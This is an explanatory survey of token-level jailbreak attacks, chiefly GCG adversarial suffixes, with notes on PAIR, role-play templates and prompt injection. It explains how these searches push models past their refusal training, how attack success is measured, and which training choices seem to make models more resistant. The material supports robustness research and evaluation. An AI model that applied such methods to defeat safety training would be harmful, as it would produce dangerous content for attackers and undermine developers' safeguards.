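# Why some language models resist token-level optimization attacks better than others: the role of training choices

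## How token-level attacks work and how resistance to them is measured

Before releasing a language model as a chatbot, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. A token-level optimization attack automatically searches for a string of text that gets around the refusal when added to the unchanged request. The string often reads as gibberish because a program assembles it piece by piece purely for its effect on the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the version that most later work uses.

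Models differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 33 models and defenses and found large gaps between model families, which they attributed mainly to training data and procedures. Researchers have since proposed more specific explanations: the tokenizer, the safety data, the training algorithm, how the model learns to refuse, training on attacks, defenses that act on the model's internal activations, and model size. Testing any of these explanations requires a measure of resistance, which depends on the choice of attack, budget and judge, and these choices vary between papers.

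### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Two models may split the same sentence in different places. The smallest model in the openly documented *K2-Horizon* (2026) family has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the larger models have about 250,000, so the smallest needs more tokens for the same text.

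Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a response, it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Refusal is therefore a matter of degree. After a harmful request, a safety-trained model assigns most of the probability to tokens that begin a refusal, but it still assigns a small probability to tokens that begin an agreement. Token-level attacks try to increase that small probability.

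These probabilities come from training, which proceeds in stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (15.1 trillion tokens for the largest *K2-Horizon* model). The product is a base model, which knows a great deal but has no settled habit of answering questions or of declining them. Everything after that goes under the name of post-training, and in the usual order it has three parts:

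- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model learns to imitate example responses. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals.
- **Preference optimization.** The model learns to favor the better of two responses to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a second model that predicts human preferences and hands out rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model from the pairs themselves and skips the second model.
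- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and correct attempts earn a reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code as the typical uses, so the purpose is ability more than safety.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu 3, an open model family, after each stage of its training, which ran from SFT to DPO to RLVR. Many current models don't follow this sequence. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now include a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and only then ran supervised fine-tuning. Developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference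 tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. The same guide stresses that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reward one that never occurs. If a model never refuses, reinforcement learning has no refusals to strengthen, so safety also depends on the earlier stages.

### The objective and the search in GCG

GCG does not aim at the harmful content itself. It aims at the first few words of the response. Zou and colleagues built on an earlier observation that a model which has begun by agreeing tends to carry on and deliver, so they chose as the target a short opening that accepts the request and restates it. The string that the search adds to the end of the request is the adversarial suffix. Write $r$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The attack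 looks for the suffix that minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is the negative log probability of the agreeing opening, so it falls as that opening becomes more likely. As an invented example, suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. The opening's probability is their product, 0.004, and the loss is about 5.5. If a suffix raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.486 and the loss is about 0.7. Most of the improvement comes from the first token, which mostly determines whether the model refuses or agrees.

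The target restates the request so that the model's agreement is tied to it. A complete harmful answer would be too specific a target, because there are many ways to comply and the model may be more likely to produce a different one. A single word of agreement would be too loose, because the search could find a suffix that makes the model say that word but then ignore the request and do something else.

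Finding the suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. A program can't change a token slightly, the way it can brighten a pixel, so it has to replace one token with another. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are a million possible single replacements at every step, far too many to try. GCG narrows them down using the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. From the gradients, it estimates how much each replacement would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because it treats replacing a token as a small change. GCG therefore samples some of the promising replacements, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this process from the new suffix until the loss is low enough or it reaches a preset limit.

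GCG combined techniques that already existed in 2023. The older method AutoPrompt works in nearly the same way, but it chooses one token position before searching for a replacement, whereas GCG considers replacements at all positions at once. This small change had a large effect. In Zou and colleagues' test on the open model Vicuna, GCG forced an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. GCG requires a lot of computation, however, and Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-center GPU to produce one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters.

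The objective also suggests how a model might resist the attack. Training may make agreeing openings so unlikely that the search can't raise their probability enough. Or the model may produce an agreeing opening but return to a refusal a sentence later, so that the attack fails despite a low loss. A less reassuring possibility is that a working suffix exists but the gradients are too poor a guide to find it.

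### Attacks in ordinary language

Other attacks change the wording of a prompt rather than optimizing individual tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran two of them alongside GCG. In PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement), a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's responses. JailBroken inserts the request into templates from a fixed list, such as a role-play frame. Neither attack needs gradients, so both can be used against a model that an attacker can reach only through a chat window. Their prompts are mostly readable.

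Template attacks also require less computation than GCG. Each template attempt only requires the target to generate one response. Before the target generates any response, each GCG step requires a gradient computation and a run of the model for every candidate token swap. On the base version of Tulu 3, where all three attacks eventually succeeded on every request, GCG used 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half of the requests.

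A model that resists GCG may still comply with a role-play request or a persuasive argument, and a model that resists those may still fail against GCG. A suffix found by GCG is usually very unlike anything in the safety data, while a role-play request resembles text that people write and developers can collect. In HarmBench, no model withstood every attack, and no attack succeeded against every model. Resistance can therefore be measured only against a specific attack with a specific budget.

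### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response that a judge labels harmful. With $N$ requests, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the judge labels the $i$-th response harmful and 0 if not,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i .$$

Some models comply with a fair number of harmful requests even without an attack, and the plain attack success rate (ASR) includes those requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) therefore reports ΔASR, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, set to zero if the difference is negative. A model that answers 30% of harmful requests without the suffix and 50% with it has an ASR of 50% and a ΔASR of 20 points. ΔASR isolates the suffix's effect, but a model with hardly any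 safety training can score low on it because it rarely refused to begin with.

Success rates are comparable only if experimenters counted successes in the same way, and often they did not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and a rival method on 89%. GCG was given one response per request, while the rival was given 392 and succeeded if any of them was harmful. If a model complies with a request just 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful response with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Success rates also depend on whether experimenters search for a new suffix for each request or, as Meade and colleagues did, for a single suffix that works on 25 requests, which is harder to find.

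The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether an attack worked. Early work counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) adopted this rule from Zou and colleagues. The rule counts an attack as successful even if the model refuses in unusual words or produces nonsense. Response length matters too, since a longer response has more room for a stock phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change the measured rate by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. Meade and colleagues stopped at 64, though with a different kind of judge.

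Most researchers now use a language model as the judge. This is a clear improvement (the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on its validation set), but these judges can still be unreliable. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to several attacks, including GCG, and found that common judges did little better than chance. One automatic judge had already labeled every response in the set harmful, so the set leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test and that any judge gets right. Still, the result shows that a reported success may well be false. When the researchers corrected for this in one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate turned out to have the lowest.

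For a comparison between models, the worst case is a judge that errs differently on each. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss harm in one model's responses and to see too much of it in the other's. This bears directly on explanations of resistance. Training that changes how a model phrases its refusals can change the score without changing how often the model complies. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two models is weak evidence unless someone has checked the judge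 on both. A gap between 5% and 80% is much harder to explain away.

### Direct, transfer and adaptive attacks

In a direct attack, the attacker optimizes the suffix on the model being tested. GCG needs the model's weights for this because its search uses gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes the suffix on a different model and then tries it on the target, which is the only way to use GCG against a model available solely through a company's interface. Zou and colleagues reported transfer rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models they had optimized on, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Meade and colleagues later found that transfer among 13 open models was poor and inconsistent.

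A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the target is resistant, or just that the suffix is specific to the model it was optimized on. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on a half-billion-parameter model, where GCG succeeded on 99% of requests, and then tested them on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. As optimization on the small model continued, the success rate on Qwen3 rose quickly, then leveled off at 15%. We can't tell from this result how Qwen3 would do under a direct attack. Direct attacks are better evidence about the effect of training, provided the search was long enough.

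In an adaptive attack, the attacker redesigns the method around the particular defense. Running GCG unchanged on a newly defended model is direct but not adaptive. For example, if the defense trains the model never to produce the usual agreeing opening, an adaptive attacker would pick a different target. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only adaptive attacks with ample computation can support a claim of robustness. They tested 12 published defenses with such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

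They used human attackers and language models as well as gradient searches, and they regard gradient methods for language models as still unreliable. A low GCG success rate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, but it can help identify what causes resistance. If two models differ in one training choice and the same attack succeeds much less often on one of them, that choice affected resistance to the attack, even if a stronger attack would break both.

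### The cost of breaking a model

A success rate measures an attack at only one budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure how much work an attacker must do to break a model, an approach borrowed from computer security. They count this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with $P$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes roughly $2PL$ FLOPs. Adding up the model runs and gradient computations gives the FLOPs for each step of any attack, so GCG, rewriting and templates can be compared on one scale.

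Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and $C(\lambda)$ the average computation spent per request up to that point, where an attack that succeeds stops spending. Plotting $R$ against $C$ as the number of steps grows gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the cost at which the curve first reaches one half:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}.$$

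If the attack never gets that far within the budget, the value is infinite. A companion measure, average efficiency, uses the area under the curve to measure how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. It can distinguish between two models even when both curves stay below one half.

A hypothetical example shows what the curve adds. An attacker tries 100 harmful requests on two models of the same size, using 50 trillion operations (50 TFLOPs) per step on either model. The attack succeeds on half the requests at step 40 on model A and at step 400 on model B. On both models, it succeeds on another 30 requests at step 500, where the attacker stops.

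| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 40 steps | 50% | 0% |
| Success rate at 400 steps | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate at 500 steps | 80% | 80% |
| Compute to 50% risk | 2,000 TFLOPs | 20,000 TFLOPs |

A researcher who runs the attack for 500 steps reports that models A and B are equally weak, while one who stops at 40 steps reports that B is immune. Both measurements are correct, but neither shows that B takes ten times as many steps to break as A.

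Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so by this measure a model with twice the parameters will look about twice as hard to break even if it gives way after the same number of steps. Larger models can therefore seem more resistant than they are. The curves in *Risk Under Pressure* also cover at most ten attack steps, compared with 500 in Zou and colleagues' experiments and an average of about 1,730 in those of Meade and colleagues. An infinite value in *Risk Under Pressure* means that GCG had not broken half the requests by the tenth step, but it might still have done so by the five-hundredth.

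## What comparing finished models can and cannot establish

Large differences in resistance became clear only when researchers ran the same attacks on many models. Earlier papers had each chosen their own requests, judge and response length. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine such setups, too different for their success rates to be comparable. In HarmBench, they ran the same 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. Success rates differed widely between model families but were similar for models of different sizes within a family. They concluded that training data and algorithms matter far more than size. The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends on what else differs between the families.

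### GCG success rates by model

The text portion of HarmBench has 400 requests, made up of 200 self-contained "standard" requests, 100 that refer to an accompanying background text, and 100 for copyrighted material. An attack on a copyright request succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text. GCG succeeded on no more than 10% of these requests for any model. These low rates pull the overall averages down and closer together, so the standard requests show the differences between models more clearly.

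The table below gives GCG's success rate on the standard requests and on all 400, with a separate suffix optimized directly on each model for each request. It also gives the rate for standard requests with no attack. The second column summarizes how Mazeika and colleagues describe each model's safety training. In red teaming, people try to provoke harmful responses so that developers can correct them.

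| Model | Safety training | No attack, standard (%) | GCG, standard (%) | GCG, all text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B / 13B / 70B | Several rounds of human red teaming | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 34.5 / 28.0 / 36.0 | 32.5 / 30.0 / 37.5 |
| Orca 2 7B / 13B | None explicit | 41.0 / 44.0 | 56.0 / 58.0 | 46.0 / 50.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | None specific | 74.0 | 75.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 7B / 14B | Training data annotated for safety concerns | 7.0 / 9.5 | 79.5 / 83.5 | 59.2 / 62.9 |
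| Baichuan 2 7B / 13B | Filtered pretraining data, red teaming, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | 14.0 / 12.5 | 80.5 / 87.0 | 61.5 / 62.3 |
| Koala 7B / 13B | Adversarial prompts in the fine-tuning data | 49.5 / 29.5 | 82.5 / 83.0 | 60.5 / 61.8 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | None specific | 50.5 | 85.5 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B | None specific | 46.0 | 88.0 | 69.8 |
| Starling 7B | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.0 | 89.0 | 66.0 |
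| Vicuna 7B / 13B | Imitation of conversations with closed models | 21.5 / 13.5 | 90.0 / 87.0 | 65.5 / 67.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | None; tuned for helpfulness | 83.0 | 90.5 | 69.5 |

GCG succeeded on about a third of the standard requests against Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, and on 56% to 91% against every other model in the table. Chance can't explain that gap, but it could explain the differences within the Llama 2 family. With 200 requests per model, two equally resistant models can easily differ by up to nine points, and the 13B and 70B versions differ by eight.

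Some models in the table complied with many requests even without an attack. Zephyr complied with 83% of the standard requests, which left GCG little room to raise the rate. SOLAR's rate rose by only one point under attack, so ΔASR, which subtracts the rate without an attack, would wrongly rank it as the most resistant model in the table. Comparing Llama 2 Chat with models like these mostly shows that Llama 2 Chat had safety training and the others did not.

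Qwen, Baichuan 2 and Vicuna 13B make better comparisons with Llama 2 Chat. They refused 86% to 93% of the standard requests when there was no attack, yet GCG succeeded on 80% to 87%. A model can therefore learn to refuse plain harmful requests and gain almost no resistance to an optimized suffix, so Llama 2 Chat had learned something more or something different.

Llama 2 Chat's advantage also depends on the kind of request. On the 100 requests with background text, GCG's success rate was 58% to 68% against the three Llama 2 models and 68% to 95% against the others. The largest Llama 2 model resisted these attacks no better than the smaller Orca 2. Whatever protects Llama 2 Chat works best on short, blunt requests, which may be closer to the examples in its safety training.

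### From model families to training

Mazeika and colleagues' inference has two stated premises and one that they leave implicit:

1. Within a family, success rates hardly change with size.
2. Between families, success rates change a great deal.
3. The members of a family share their training data and procedures and differ mainly in size.

If all three hold, then size contributes little and something in the training contributes a lot.

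The first premise holds for the sizes and attacks tested, but the range of sizes is narrow for GCG. Apart from Llama 2, the families in the table cover only 7 to 14 billion parameters, because Mazeika and colleagues did not run direct GCG on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The result also depends on the version of the attack. When GCG had to find one suffix that worked on many standard requests at once, its success rate on Llama 2 Chat fell from 20.0% at 7 billion parameters to 8.7% at 13 billion and 5.5% at 70 billion. Other families showed no steady trend (on Baichuan 2 the rate rose with size), so this doesn't establish that larger models are safer, but "independent of size" is too strong as a general statement.

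The third premise is only roughly true of Llama 2 Chat. Meta used rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses and then trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. Meta generated those responses only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on them too, so the smaller models learned partly by imitating the largest. That could be one reason the three behave so similarly under attack, and it means they aren't three independent tests of the same training method.

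"Training data and procedures" covers nearly everything that distinguishes one model family from another, including the pretraining text, the safety examples, the training algorithm, and the wording of refusals. Families also differ in ways that aren't training in the ordinary sense, such as the tokenizer and the format that marks where a user's message begins and ends. HarmBench shows that something among these differences has a large effect on robustness, but it can't show which part is responsible.

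Three of the families share the same pretraining and architecture, so neither can explain the differences between them. Orca 2 and the version of Vicuna in HarmBench are both fine-tuned from Llama 2, the base model under Llama 2 Chat. At 7 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests for Llama 2 Chat, 56.0% for Orca 2 and 90.0% for Vicuna. Choices made after pretraining can therefore change the success rate by more than 50 points. This is the firmest conclusion about causes that the released models allow, and it is narrower than the one Mazeika and colleagues drew. Pretraining might matter too, but this comparison can't show its effect because all three models share it.

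Among the ordinary released models that GCG attacked directly, only the Llama 2 Chat family is strongly resistant, so anything unique to that family would fit the data equally well as an explanation. The other families still help rule out explanations that are too simple. Baichuan 2, for example, also went through red teaming and reinforcement learning for harmlessness, but GCG broke it on more than 80% of standard requests. Those steps are evidently not enough by themselves, so either their amount, quality or combination must matter, or the cause is something else.

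### What Meta combined in Llama 2 Chat

Llama 2 Chat shows how many ingredients a single row of the table can contain. Meta left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly because it expected a model that had seen such text to need fewer safety examples later. Vicuna and Orca 2 inherited the same pretraining, so this choice can't explain why they did worse. The differences come from the later steps, in which Meta did all of the following:

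- Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. They varied the style of the prompts, using false premises, metaphors, role play, misspellings and languages other than English. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to RLHF.
- For RLHF, annotators wrote more provocative prompts and picked the safer of two responses. Meta trained one reward model for safety and a separate one for helpfulness. The safety score took over whenever a prompt carried a warning tag or a response scored badly on safety.
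- Meta also placed an instruction to behave responsibly in front of hostile prompts, collected the resulting responses, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. This is called context distillation. Meta kept a distilled response only if the safety reward model preferred it to the original.
- More than 350 people took part in red teaming, and their findings went back into training over several months.

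The guidelines for annotators also prescribed a form for safe answers, in which the model addresses any immediate safety concern, explains the risks and then offers further information if possible. Llama 2 Chat therefore differs from Vicuna both in how it refuses and in how often it was trained on refusals.

None of these steps was aimed at GCG. The misspelled prompts were the closest item in Meta's list to an optimized suffix, but the resemblance is loose. Llama 2 Chat's resistance to GCG looks like a side effect of training for other kinds of attack. Vicuna's developers took none of these steps and instead fine-tuned a base model on people's conversations with closed models such as GPT-4. Because the two models differ in all of these steps at once, comparing them can't identify which step produced the resistance.

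### Better evidence than a comparison of released models

Comparisons of released models are the weakest of roughly three kinds of evidence on training choices, because developers did not design the models to be comparable. These comparisons can show that a difference exists and rule out simple explanations. They are more informative when two models share the same base, as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat do.

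Comparing successive checkpoints of one model, which are copies saved at different points in training, gives better evidence than comparing finished models. Checkpoints from the same run share a tokenizer, an architecture and all earlier training. If the attack success rate is measured the same way at two checkpoints and changes, something in the training between them caused the change. In Tulu 3, for example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that ten steps of GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after SFT and 52% after DPO.

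Even a single training stage combines several changes, though fewer than the full training process. Moving from SFT to DPO changes the algorithm, but it also adds new data and further training, and the result depends on the model that SFT produced. Meta's red-teaming results for Llama 2 Chat are similarly hard to interpret. Over successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew a violating response fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per red teamer per hour. Each version also had new preference data, better reward models and changes informed by earlier red teaming, so the drop reflects their combined effect.

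The best evidence comes from an ablation, in which a researcher trains two copies of a model from the same starting point, changes a single ingredient, and runs the same attack on both. HarmBench comes close to this with R2D2, an adversarially trained model built on the same base as Zephyr. GCG succeeded on 5.5% of all text requests against R2D2, compared with 69.5% against Zephyr. A clean ablation also keeps the amount of training equal and repeats each run with several random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. The researcher should also report how often each copy refuses harmless requests, and harmful ones without the attack, because otherwise a model that refuses nearly everything would look like a success.

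Even a clean ablation measures an ingredient's effect only with the other ingredients held fixed. If resistance requires both varied safety data and a certain algorithm, removing either would destroy it, so separate ablations would make each ingredient look responsible for the whole effect. Ablations also take a lot of compute, which pushes researchers towards small models and short training runs. A result from a brief fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a large model that went through months of safety work. Released models can help check an ablation's result. If the ablation has identified a cause, models that have the ingredient should on the whole resist better, and a clear exception like Baichuan 2 is a reason to doubt or refine the explanation.

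### Measurement errors that resemble an effect of training

All three designs depend on the measured success rate, which several common errors can shift for one model but not another. These errors are worse than ordinary noise because training itself can cause them.

In the simplest case, response length alone can shift the score by up to 30 points under the older rule, which only checks for stock refusal phrases. A training method that makes a model wordier can therefore appear to improve its resistance even though the model complies just as often. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the rule on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, it was right 45% of the time. On harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, it was right 28% of the time. Their own classifier scored 96% and 98% on the same tests.

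The older rule also inflates the results of GCG in particular. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan and Li found that a rule based on the opening words of the response substantially overestimated the attack's success compared with judgments by GPT-4o. This is to be expected, because GCG is optimized only to produce an agreeing opening.

Replacing the rule with a language-model judge removes the worst of this but introduces biases that depend on which model is being judged. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) ran two common judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the judges' verdicts varied by up to 24% depending on which model had generated the responses. All four models compared were derived from Mistral 7B, so a judge's bias can differ even between models that share a base model. This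 matters for ablations, which compare models with a common origin by design.

Style alone can have a similar effect. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the same responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If two models both truly fail on 60% of requests, a difference that large in the judge's miss rate would make their measured failure rates differ by about 14 points.

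Using several judges only partly solves the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to human labels. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The test set excluded easy cases, but a difference like this between models still distorts comparisons. Having people read a sample of responses from each model is slower but more reliable. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 responses per new attack or defense.

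Judge error is very unlikely to explain the HarmBench gap, because the judge agreed so closely with human labels. The judge was a retrained copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, one of the models under test, so it is reasonable to suspect it. But suppose the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat had truly failed as often as Vicuna, on 90% of standard requests. To bring the measured rate down to 34.5%, the judge would have had to miss 62% of Llama 2 Chat's harmful responses while catching essentially all of Vicuna's.

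Details of the attack software can also change the measured success rate by more than many claimed improvements do. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of message format, token filter and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it dropped to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Two papers could therefore report very different resistance for the same model. The usual test sets are also small, which makes the estimates imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

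A small attack budget creates a different problem, because a model that only takes longer to break can appear immune. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 runs of the model per request for GCG with its default settings. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 runs, which is 0.5% as many.

The way a test selects tokens can also exaggerate differences between models. HarmBench, like most tests, has the model choose the most probable token every time. If a suffix leaves an agreeing first token at 49% probability and a refusing one at 51%, the test records a refusal. Training that shifts each probability by two points can reverse that result, although a user who sampled responses normally would see hardly any change. Beyer and colleagues argue for drawing several responses per prompt under realistic settings, which would show how small the shift is.

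Finally, training may hinder one search method while leaving the model just as easy to break by other means. Nearly all GCG tests use target openings with the same stock phrase of agreement. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model that usually agrees in other words is harder to push towards that phrase, so it appears more resistant than it is. The HarmBench results for Orca 2 may be an example. Suffixes optimized directly on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 56.0% of standard requests, while suffixes optimized on Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna and then tried on Orca 2 succeeded on 82.4%. An attacker with access to the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one without, so the direct search must have missed suffixes that work. Orca 2's middling position in the table therefore reflects the limits of the search more than the model's resistance. An attack that evolves prompts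 from human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 97.5% of the same requests.

Llama 2 Chat also resists attacks that don't use gradients, so its resistance does not come only from obstructing gradient searches. The evolved jailbreaks succeeded on at most 1% of standard requests and PAIR on at most 15%, while direct GCG remained the most effective attack. These results cover only the standard attacks of early 2024, and Nasr and colleagues later defeated 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks.

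### Evidence on newer models

HarmBench's models date from 2023 and early 2024. No 2026 study appears to run one optimizer directly, with a full budget, across the current generation of models. The closest is by Ehghaghi and colleagues, who tested ten models from three families, nine of them directly, with the same GCG settings throughout. The ranking of models was nearly the same on a second set of requests. The ten-step budget and maximum model size of 8 billion parameters limit how far the results apply to the systems most people use.

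After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 81% of requests for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 36% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The two models have the same developer and are nearly the same size, so the gap most likely comes from changes between generations. Data on one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor, even under the same brand name.

The evidence for closed models is weaker still, because it comes only from transfer attacks. In HarmBench, transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 14.0% of standard requests for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and on 1.2% for Claude 2. The researchers could not switch off the filters on Claude's interface, so the second figure describes the filters and the model together. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a newer transfer test using prompt injection, in which an attacker hides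 instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes optimized on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded in 24% to 30% of attempts on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Low transfer rates don't show how a model would do under a direct attack.

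## Tokenizer and chat template

GCG searches over tokens, and each model family has its own vocabulary, so the tokenizer could help explain why one family resists better than another. A larger vocabulary gives the attack more strings to search through. A token sequence that works during the search may also change when the attacker converts it to text and the model's tokenizer splits that text again. Model families differ in their chat templates too, which are the sets of markers that show who is speaking.

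### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which developers run over a large body of text before they train the model. BPE starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given string always produces the same tokens. Researchers call this split the canonical tokenization.

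Many different token sequences can spell the same string. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. Suppose GCG's search ends on a suffix that contains the token "peng" followed by "uin". If the attacker pastes the text into a chat window, the tokenizer produces "p" and "enguin", so the model receives an input that the search never tested. Attack software can discard such candidates, but that leaves fewer to choose from at each step. This may hinder the search more with some tokenizers than with others, though no study appears to have measured it.

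### Vocabulary size and the search

The vocabulary counts in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) include 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,256 for Llama 3. A suffix of 20 tokens can therefore take

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90} \quad\text{or}\quad 128{,}256^{20} \approx 10^{102}$$

forms. Llama 3 has about a trillion times as many possible suffixes, which sounds like a serious obstacle.

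A larger vocabulary does not necessarily make a model harder to attack. Even for an attacker who guesses at random, the difficulty depends on the share of strings that work, not the total number of strings. If one string in a billion works, a random search needs about a billion guesses on average with either vocabulary. The larger vocabulary makes the search harder only if it lowers the share of strings that work.

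GCG also tests only a small part of the vocabulary at each step. It draws the replacements for each position from a short list, whose length the attacker sets. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), for example, the list had 256 tokens for each of ten positions, or 2,560 possible replacements, and the attack tried 128 of them per step. Those numbers stay the same whether the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens or 128,256. A larger vocabulary could help the attacker, since its best 256 tokens should look at least as promising as the best 256 from a smaller one. But it could hurt the attacker if the gradients are less reliable for rare tokens.

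The success rates in HarmBench are evidence against the vocabulary explanation. GCG succeeded more than twice as often on Baichuan 2 and Qwen, which have vocabularies of about 126,000 and 152,000 tokens, as on Llama 2 Chat, which has a smaller one.

Newer models don't fit the vocabulary-size explanation either. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimized suffixes for single requests and then tried each one on hundreds of others. The average suffix worked on 2% of requests for Llama 3.1, 11% for Gemma 2 and 35% for Qwen2.5. Gemma 2 has by far the largest vocabulary of the three, at about 256,000 tokens, but its rate was in the middle. The models also ranged from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so this comparison can't show what caused the order.

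### Different resistance with the same tokenizer

Models that share a tokenizer can differ widely in how well they resist attacks, which suggests that the tokenizer doesn't cause most of the variation. Llama 2 Chat, Orca 2 and Vicuna all use Llama 2's tokenizer, yet GCG's success rates against them differ by more than 50 percentage points. The Tulu 3 checkpoints also share a tokenizer, and GCG succeeded more often after DPO than after SFT.

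Resistance also occurs with more than one tokenizer. R2D2, the adversarially trained model in HarmBench, is built on Mistral 7B, which uses a different tokenizer from Llama 2. R2D2 resists GCG far better than Zephyr, which has the same base model and tokenizer.

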